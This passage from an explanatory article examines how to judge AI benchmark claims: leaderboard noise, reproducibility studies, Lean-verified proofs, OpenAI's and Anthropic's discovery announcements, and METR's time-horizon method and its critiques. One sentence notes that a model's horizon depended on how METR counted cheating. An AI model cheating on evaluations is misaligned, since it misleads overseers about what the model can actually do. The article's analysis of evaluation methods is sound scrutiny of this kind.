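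Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the paper's authors had submitted models to the site. Much of the disagreement is about the size of the noise. The best of 50 equal variants should score about 2.2 standard errors above its true level by chance, so LMArena's figure of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. The intervals for the identical copies imply a standard error of about 11, which would put the best of 27 equal variants about 22 points too high. If the variants differ in quality, part of the gain from choosing the best is real.

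New data can show whether a variant scored well because of luck or quality, since luck on the first test doesn't carry over to the next. LMArena said it would label a model's rating "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. On an ordinary benchmark, a company could use one set of questions to choose a variant and report its score on another set.

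Leaderboards create a similar problem because they involve many comparisons. In 20 comparisons of equally good models, on average one difference will appear significant at the usual 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

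### When an announcement has no error bars

NIST's draft practices for benchmark evaluations recommend reporting uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. A separate NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), demonstrates a more elaborate method using results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. The method estimates each question's difficulty as well as each model's accuracy, and can measure uncertainty more efficiently than simpler approaches.

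When a company gives only two percentages, a reader can still make a rough estimate. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For scores near 70%, with one answer per question, this gives the following thresholds:

| Number of questions | Standard error of one score | Gap needed if unpaired | Gap needed if paired (Wang's rule) |
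|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.4 points | 23 points | 16 points |
| 198 | 3.3 points | 9 points | 6 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 5.7 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 4 points | 2.8 points |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |

The figures for 30 questions are especially rough, and groups of related questions would raise all the thresholds. Averaging several answers per question can lower the thresholds considerably. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, pairing reduces the smallest detectable gap from 11 points to 8, and that combining pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

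By this rule, the invented company's four-point gain is borderline until the company publishes the results for each task. Chance cannot explain the 57-point rise on SWE-bench Pro, because even without pairing, the standard error of that difference is about 2 points on 731 tasks.

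## Checking whether others can reproduce the result

Even if the invented company publishes its results task by task and the four-point gap proves larger than the noise, a reader still has only the company's word for both scores. The next check is whether anyone outside the company has obtained the same result, and how.

### Four levels of confirmation

| Support for the result | What it makes unlikely | What can still be wrong |
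|---|---|---|
| The developer's own figure | Very little, beyond outright invention | Bugs, a lucky run, a favourable choice of results |
| A rerun by an outsider with the same set-up | A slip in the calculation, a lucky run, selective reporting | Faults in the set-up itself, such as bad questions or leaked answers |
| An independent test with a new set-up | A result that depends on one harness, one prompt or (if the questions are new) one set of questions | Faults that both tests have in common |
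| Confirmation by experts in the field | A mistaken finding, or one that was already known | How the model reached it, at what cost and with how much help |

Even a result obtained by an outsider can depend heavily on the set-up, as GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 did. Rerunning a test with the same set-up therefore does not replace testing with a new one.

Experts can confirm a finding without using the model. For example, a mathematician can check a proof line by line. But only full records or a rerun can support claims about the process, such as that the model found the proof alone or for a certain price.

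The Association for Computing Machinery uses "reproducibility" for a rerun with the original materials and "replicability" for a test with independently made ones. Other researchers swap the two terms or use them interchangeably, so it is safer to look at what the outsiders did than to rely on the term.

### Why language models are hard to rerun

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can keep running the same model for years. Developers of most frontier models keep the weights secret, so outsiders have to send their questions to a company's servers and trust that the same model is still answering. The company may also withdraw the model. Some results come from models the company has never released, and outsiders cannot rerun those tests at all.

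An outsider with access to the right model still needs the prompts and the harness, which companies often don't publish in full. Cost is another obstacle. Epoch AI's single run of the five models on FrontierMath Erdős cost roughly $20,000, and few university groups could afford to repeat it several times. If the test questions are secret, only their owner can run the test or allow someone else to.

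Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, measured how often such obstacles prevent a rerun. They examined 85 papers from two 2024 software-engineering conferences, of which 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete, and only five of those would run. The researchers repeated each of the five experiments up to 30 times, or until they had spent about $500, and checked whether the published figures fell inside the range that contained 95% of their own results. They reproduced two of the five papers in part and none in full.

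Nobody managed to test the other 64 papers, so their results may still be correct. Of the 85 papers, 35 supplied no code or data, and 15 more supplied too little to use. Among the 18 that looked complete, missing files and unspecified software versions were the most common problems. Withdrawn models affected five, the only problem that Angermeir and colleagues considered specific to commercial language models.

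The largest mismatch was in a study of how well GPT-4 translates computer code. The paper reported that 79.9% of translations from Python worked, but in the reruns 46% to 55% did. The paper did not state which version of GPT-4 it used. The gap might come from a different version, different supporting software or a fault in the original experiment, and the reruns could not show which. The gap is a good reason not to rely on the 79.9% figure today, but it does not prove that the figure was false at the time.

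The results of a study that used a language model to sort the messages in computer logs reproduced much better. The published value fell inside the expected range in 25 of 32 cases, and most of the others were close. One or two misses would be normal even if nothing had changed, because a 95% range leaves out one result in 20. "Fully reproduced" is therefore a harsh standard for papers that report dozens of numbers.

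A match can also be weak evidence if the expected range is wide. In a study of GPT-3.5 as a detector of security flaws, the published precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) was 75.2%. This fell within the expected range of 53% to 81%, but so would many quite different results.

These were academic experiments on older models, often run with the researchers' own code. Developers' scores on standard benchmarks may be easier to reproduce, as they were on GPQA-Diamond, because other people already have the questions and the grader. The lack of an outside rerun is a reason to be cautious about a developer's score, but not to assume it is inflated.

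### What a machine-checked proof settles

If the developer publishes a mathematical proof in Lean, anyone can run the checking program on it without access to the model. If the proof passes and the code contains no extra assumptions or placeholders for missing steps, the formal statement follows from the basic rules of mathematics.

*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post by noze, explains that a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem the developer claims to have proved. For example, it is an open question whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who wrote "odd numbers" instead of "primes" in the formal statement could prove that version in a line, and Lean would accept the proof.

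Translations into Lean can contain serious errors. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a Meta paper from May 2026 claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks but was full of errors. In September, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines long, and experts concluded that the proof was sound. These translations therefore seem to have improved quickly, but the experts' verdict was still an important part of the evidence.

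A valid Lean proof also does not show that the written proof beside it is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, with an incorrect proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, Astra used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof even though the written one was wrong.

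They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's most famous result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. It published a paper and a Lean version. At one step, the paper's estimate requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean estimate requires five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument.

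Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean version is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper still needs someone to check that step.

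Lean also cannot show that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. A formal check of those proofs would have succeeded without revealing that they were already published.

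### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they covered 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair a proof.

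About 42% of the manuscripts' main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*; Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. For these results, people still need to check whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim and whether the result is new and interesting. For the others, readers have only OpenAI's assurance that the proof is correct until a specialist reads it.

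That reading has been slow. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, and that only one was formally verified. It also quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The mathematicians in the article thought understanding all the material could take months or years.

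The same article mentions only the original three withdrawals. Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this is not an error rate, because mathematicians can find errors only in manuscripts they have read carefully. Still, only a very large number of errors would undo the main claim. If each of the 372 groups of papers had one main result, and every result without a Lean proof were wrong, about 156 results would remain.

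OpenAI has released less about a later claim. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, and that the committee first wanted to be convinced the proof was correct. Until others can read the proof, the claim has much weaker support than even an unformalised manuscript in the October collection.

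### How many attempts, and with whose help

In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents results on long-standing problems. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but that it did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

If OpenAI had tried only those ten, a solution would have cost at most $2,000. If it had tried 1,000 at the same price, the total would have been $2 million, or $200,000 per solution. Someone deciding whether to use the model on a new problem would expect very different results in the two cases.

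OpenAI added in October that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each of the 372 groups corresponds to one of those problems, OpenAI published results for about 9% of them, or about 4% counting only the estimated 156 groups with a Lean proof. The model may also have solved problems that OpenAI did not consider worth publishing, which would make its true success rate higher.

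Any such success rate is hard to interpret without the list of failures. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve. Because the questions were so specialised, several mathematicians also suspect that the model proposed some of them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer a question about this. A model that chooses its own problems may favour those it can solve, so its success rate would not measure how well it does on the questions mathematicians already care about.

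Human help matters for the same reason. Most of the October results came from one fixed procedure that used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists exceptions, including two of the best-known results, on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture. Those two are evidence of what the model can achieve with special effort, so an estimate of what it will usually achieve with three hours' worth of computing should exclude them.

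If an outside group fixes the number of problems in advance, nobody can hide the failures, though people can still help the model. For First Proof, a challenge in February 2026, mathematicians chose ten research-level problems, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped set up the challenge, has asked how to judge the AI's share of the work once people are involved.

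A panel of mathematicians that advises AI companies has urged them to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. For the October release, OpenAI supplied estimates of the computing and the number of problems attempted, but did not publish the prompts or name the model.

### Anthropic's enzyme claim

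In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in the genes of viruses. The evidence is different for each of the claims in the announcement: that the system exists, that it was previously unknown, that it may be useful for editing genes, and that Claude found it with little human direction.

Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme.

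Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their work but had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts about it. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre raises the possibility that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system.

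If Mestre is right that the findings are essentially the same, his work supports the claim that the system exists, because a second group identified it, but Claude was not the first to find it. Claude may still not have copied the finding, since two groups searching similar data can notice the same pattern. The Copenhagen group's dated files could establish who was first. To learn whether Claude worked it out alone, outsiders would need the exact prompts, the agents' records and a way to check the training data. According to the Irish Times, Anthropic's report did not include the exact prompts.

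The claim about gene editing has the least support. When Scripps News reported on the dispute in October, no peer-reviewed journal had published the research, and Anthropic had not determined what the viral sequences do. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary. Laboratory experiments could settle whether the system edits genes, regardless of who found it.

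### What an audit trail would cost

Ganhotra proposes that no coding benchmark should have a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include the audit results, a second score on cleaner tasks, any requirements that the tests enforce but the instructions omit, the precautions against leaked answers, and any remaining uncertainty. He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks.

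Some of this would take almost no work. OpenAI has already judged which SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, but Ganhotra points out that it did not publish its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone with a model's results for each task could recalculate its score without the broken tasks.

A new audit takes more work. If each of the five engineers in OpenAI's audit spent an hour on each of the 286 suspicious tasks, the total would be 1,430 hours, or about 36 working weeks for one person. Reviewing all 731 tasks this way would take more than 3,600 hours. But the benchmark's owner would do this only once, not for every model, and reviewing a random sample would take less time and still give an estimate of the share of broken tasks.

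Another drawback of openness is that developers can use a published list of hidden requirements to pass the faulty tests. The owner of a private benchmark would also have to reveal some questions, though it could show them to an outside auditor who agrees to keep them secret.

Auditing the test does not replace rerunning the model, and the audit's results can go out of date. Angermeir and colleagues found that half the papers with an official badge for reusable materials no longer met the badge's requirements a year later. Someone would have to maintain the audit trail for as long as companies cite the scores.

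## Reading a time horizon

Most benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty to track progress over many years. GPT-2, the leading model of 2019, would have scored zero on a test hard enough for today's models, while today's models would get nearly everything right on a test that GPT-2 could attempt. METR's time horizon avoids this by measuring a task's difficulty by the working time a human needs to complete it, which can range from a second to several months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

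### How METR measures it

The method has six steps:

1. METR collects tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software, that a program can score automatically.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four people per task. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would.
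3. A model attempts the same tasks, usually several times each. Only its success or failure counts, however long it takes.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which describes how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises.
5. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.
6. METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling appears as a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time.

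The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 came from a collection called HCAST and ranged from a minute to about 30 hours, and 7 were machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Choose the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
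| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster |

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR could not obtain valid timings for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

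The curve in the fourth step has this equation:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and a larger *β* means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is *h* = 2^(*α*/*β*). It is often easier to work with the same curve in another form, where *b* = *β* / ln 2:

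*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

### From 50% to 90%

A 50% horizon of five hours does not mean a model can be trusted with five hours of work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon on the original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%.

These two figures fix the whole curve, so they also imply a horizon for any other success rate *q*:

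*t*(*q*) = *h* × ((1 − *q*) / *q*)^(1/*b*)

At 80%, the fraction (1 − *q*)/*q* is 1/4. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, so 4^(1/*b*) = 10.7 and 1/*b* is about 1.71. At 90%, the fraction is 1/9. Since 9^1.71 is about 43, the 90% horizon is the 50% horizon of 289 minutes divided by 43, or about 7 minutes.

| Success rate | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
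| 50% | 4 h 49 min | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 min | METR's estimate |
| 90% | About 7 min | Arithmetic from the curve |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Arithmetic from the curve |

The last two figures depend on the curve's shape. Other analysts have fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. A Weibull curve can pass through the same two estimates, and it then gives about 6 minutes at 90% and between 2 and 3 seconds at 99%. The two curves nearly agree at 90% but differ almost threefold at 99%. Either curve's 99% figure would be meaningless if faulty tasks keep the highest achievable success rate below 99%.

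In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a chart of 50% success does not address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems, and that nobody has shown the trend at 95% or 99%. Kwa and colleagues did plot the trend at 80% success, and found that the horizons were roughly five times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

A model can also average 50% by always solving some tasks and never solving others, and METR's data tend toward this pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that a model's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

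Models are more consistent on a given task than the curve suggests, because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for a model. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026) that counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded in all four runs. This rule made the 50% horizon only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. It would have made the horizon about seven times shorter if all tasks of the same length had been equally hard for a model with the usual fivefold gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. Someone who knows which tasks a model can do may therefore find it quite dependable on those, but repeating a failed run will often waste money.

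Differences between tasks also make the 80% horizon ambiguous. It can mean the task length at which success on a typical task drops to 80%, or the length at which average success across all tasks drops to 80%. Zhao reports that Moss (2026) found these differences could change the 80% horizon about tenfold.

The curve is even less informative about what happens during a task. Success falls quickly at first and then more slowly as tasks lengthen, but Zhao shows that this does not support some analysts' conclusion that a model becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. If half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half 90%, average success is 50% for one-hour tasks and 41% for two-hour tasks. The risk on each task stays constant, but the second hour seems much safer than the first because most of the high-risk tasks have already failed. The horizon curve for Claude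 Opus 4.5 is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises during a task, so a user cannot infer from it whether a model that has worked well for two hours needs less supervision in the third.

### How precise the estimate is

METR can estimate a model's horizon accurately only if its suite contains many tasks of about that length, some that the model solves and some that it fails. The suite has repeatedly had too few tasks that the best models fail. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited data. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

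The estimate of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. With an interval this wide, the doubling could be mostly noise. A single new point above the trend line is weak evidence that the trend has changed, though a dozen models over several years can establish the trend fairly well.

The interval also leaves out several kinds of error. Kwa and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling the tasks, the families of related tasks and the models' attempts, but they treated the human times as exact. A scoring decision can matter more than any of these sources of error. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended mainly on how METR counted cheating.

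### Witkin's case against the chart

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is the most thorough attack on the human times. He makes five main complaints and concludes that the chart "cannot be saved".

METR timed a small, atypical group of people, recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. The 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite had 286 successful timed attempts in total, about three per task, and the same person often attempted several tasks. Witkin argues that such a group cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone "humans".

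METR also paid these people by the hour, at $50 to $100, so they earned more by working slowly. It offered bonuses for success and for speed, but only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus. Witkin infers that the scheme probably lengthened their times, though nobody has measured by how much.

Kwa and colleagues found that the maintainers of METR's own software were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors on a small set of real issues. If the same ratio applied to the whole task suite, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would correspond to 16 to 58 minutes of a maintainer's time.

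Whether that is an error depends on how someone uses the figure. The maintainers already knew the code, while the contractors were competent but new to it. Kwa and colleagues found that the models' success on these issues was consistent with the models' time horizons if task length was measured by the contractors' time. A time horizon is therefore best read as the time a skilled person new to the project would need. That is reasonable for a firm that would otherwise hire a freelancer, but it greatly overstates how much work the model would save an experienced employee.

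Fourth, the tasks are artificial. They are scored automatically, have few limits on resources, carry little penalty for a single mistake and involve nobody else. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks on 16 such features, which they called "messiness". Witkin notes that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline. But those models date from early 2025 or before, and their success rates rose at similar speeds on the messier and tidier tasks. The result is a reason to expect lower success on real work, but it doesn't suggest that progress on real work was slower.

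About 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR used. Of those 35, 11 had public solutions, and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. Contamination would make the horizons too long and might make progress look too fast, but Witkin does not estimate the size of either effect.

### Which errors change the growth rate

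Most of these complaints imply that horizons are too long. The usual reply is that this doesn't affect the trend, because if every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. Kwa and colleagues argue that even if the measurements are off by a factor of 10, the trend would lead within a decade to agents that can do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

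The reply is correct for a constant error, but such an error still delays the date at which models reach a given level by the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the error factor. With a doubling time of four months, times that are too long by a factor of ten would put every milestone about 13 months too early. With a doubling time of seven months, the same error would put them almost two years too early.

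Witkin answers that the errors are not constant. An expert may be barely faster than a newcomer at a one-minute task, which takes some minimum time whoever does it, but much faster at a task that takes the newcomer days. Correcting the times would then reduce the long ones more than the short ones, and growth would be slower than the chart suggests.

Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks but ten times too long for tasks of 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours), with the error growing steadily in between on a logarithmic scale. A reported rise in the horizon from 1 to 1,000 minutes, which is about ten doublings, would really be a rise from 1 to 100 minutes, or about 6.6 doublings. A reported doubling time of four months would then really be six months, and horizons would grow fourfold each year instead of eightfold. Growth would be substantially slower but still exponential.

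Some evidence suggests that uneven errors in time estimates can affect the measured doubling time. Kwa and colleagues repeated their method on SWE-bench Verified, using the time estimates that came with it, and found an even shorter doubling time. They suggest that these estimates may be too low for the easier tasks, which would exaggerate the difference in length between easy and hard tasks.

But some of the errors that Witkin describes would make the chart understate growth. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 timed attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Removing that overhead would shorten these tasks by a larger proportion than the long ones. The long tasks would then be longer relative to the short ones, and the estimated growth would be faster.

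### Two re-analyses

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much uncertainty in the human times affects the doubling time. The pseudonymous post appeared on LessWrong on 29 November, with its code. The analysis allowed for the small number of timings per task, for failed human attempts, and for tasks on which no human had succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would be less than two weeks for a doubling time of four months.

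The horizons moved much more:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Make all times wrong by as much as people typically differ | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 |
| Take account of failed human attempts | 28% to 47% longer |

Witkin predicted that proper confidence intervals for the human times would be "enormous". They may well be for a single task, but errors on separate tasks partly cancel out when one curve is fitted to all of them, which would explain why the intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%. An error shared by all the tasks would not cancel out. If that error were a factor of 2.3, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours, and a milestone would move by about five months, assuming a doubling time of four months.

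Witkin's critique overlooks a bias from failed attempts. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so it excludes people who worked on a task for hours and gave up. This makes hard tasks look quicker than they are and the horizons too short. The bias partly offsets the inflation from hourly pay and unfamiliar code, but at 28% to 47% it is small compared with the gap between contractors and maintainers.

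The re-analysis cannot settle the whole dispute because it uses METR's times, which do not show how a different group, such as specialists working in their own field, would have performed on long tasks. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that cannot be tested with the available data. If so, the times for those tasks would be shorter than an average engineer's, and the chart would understate growth. Witkin's theory about specialists implies that the chart overstates growth. Timing the same people on short and long tasks would help to separate these two effects.

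Nguyen and Fithian examined another assumption, that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose almost linearly over most of the range, but barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30.

A tenfold rise in the horizon can therefore represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. Most of that rise was within the flat stretch, so the chart probably exaggerates how much ability improved in those 21 months. Later gains are mostly outside the flat stretch and don't need this correction.

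The finding also undermines the estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 90% time horizon of 7 minutes. If 7-minute and 27-minute tasks are about equally difficult, a model that solves 80% of the 27-minute tasks will solve not much more than 80% of the 7-minute tasks, and its true 90% horizon may be under 2 minutes.

The time people spent on instructions could partly explain the flat stretch, though Nguyen and Fithian do not attribute it to how METR timed people. If a short task takes 12 minutes mainly because its instructions are long, that time is a poor measure of the task's difficulty.

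Nguyen and Fithian's results favour METR on the central question of whether the human times mean anything. They found that human time is a good guide to difficulty across the suite as a whole. Witkin claims that the times are too noisy for any real signal to come through, but if they were mostly noise, they would not predict which tasks models fail. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on held-out data better than METR's method did, so the horizons can be improved without being discarded. Their results do not challenge the exponential growth. Release dates play no part in fitting the curves, so the method does not build the trend in.

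Studies with other tasks reach similar conclusions about the level and trend of time horizons. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated horizons for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The absolute horizons were noisy, but growth was still exponential when the researchers removed any one model or benchmark, or kept only questions with real human times. Horizons doubled every 246 to 387 days depending on the subject, much more slowly than METR found. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It found the method useful for ranking models, but describes the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the choice of human baseline and tasks.

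Readers can check a claim such as "AI can now do 12-hour tasks" only if it includes the kind of task, the success rate, whose time the 12 hours refers to, and the confidence interval.

### The November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, addresses two of the weaknesses above, the shortage of long tasks and the reliance on automatically scored tasks. By then the old suite had become too easy for the best models, as Claude Mythos Preview's result in May had shown. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original, as well as more open-ended ones.

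Progress on verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked automatically, remained exponential. The longer tasks make it easier to tell the best models apart, but they are harder to time. Few people will spend weeks on a test, so METR relies more on estimates of how long these tasks take. If the estimates were double the true times for the longest tasks but right for shorter ones, the newest models would appear one doubling further ahead than they are. The trend would also look steeper, because the error would affect only those models. The update's robustness checks and its appendix on difficulty and human timing are therefore as important as the trend itself.

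Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new evaluations of AI, a job that METR's researchers do. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none useful. In another, models were worse than people at judging the quality of philosophical arguments.

MIT Technology Review explains that developers have improved models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which needs a clear signal of success. That signal is hard to get for work like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, but said much more work was needed.

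These results measure the current level of ability, so they cannot show that judgement is improving more slowly than coding. That would require scores from earlier models on the same tasks. The count of useful designs is also a coarse measure, because designs could improve a lot while the count stayed at zero. It would help to know how often the same staff found human researchers' designs useful when they weren't told who wrote them.

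Even so, the doubling time describes only tasks with a clear goal and an automatic check. A forecast that applies it to all of AI research assumes that models' judgement will improve as quickly. The task lengths may not apply to everyday work either. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's horizons with records of real tasks inside OpenAI and Google and finds that the tasks models complete there are far shorter.

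## Judging whether progress is speeding up

METR's doubling time describes a steady pace. Claims that the pace itself is changing are harder to establish. Judging pace requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements, and test percentages rarely form one. Suppose a company's best model scores 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on the same test in four successive years. The yearly gain falls from 23 points to 15 and then to 7, but this means progress is slowing only if going from 88% to 95% takes less improvement than going from 50% to 73%.

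A benchmark can make steady progress look like a surge followed by a slowdown. This happens when scores follow a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that METR also fits to success rates. The curve is flat at both ends because a weak model fails almost everything and a strong one passes almost everything. Under the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−ability)), three equal steps in ability from −3 to 0 take the score from 5% to 12%, 27% and 50%, which looks like acceleration. Three more steps of the same size take it to 73%, 88% and 95%, which looks like a slowdown.

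The choice of questions can also distort measured progress. If 100 of 500 coding tasks depend on handling time zones correctly, a model that learns this skill may gain 20 percentage points at once. The gain is real, but it does not show that the model has become much better at programming in general.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to put models from many years on one scale, even if they never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, which assumes that every benchmark follows a logistic curve:

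score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

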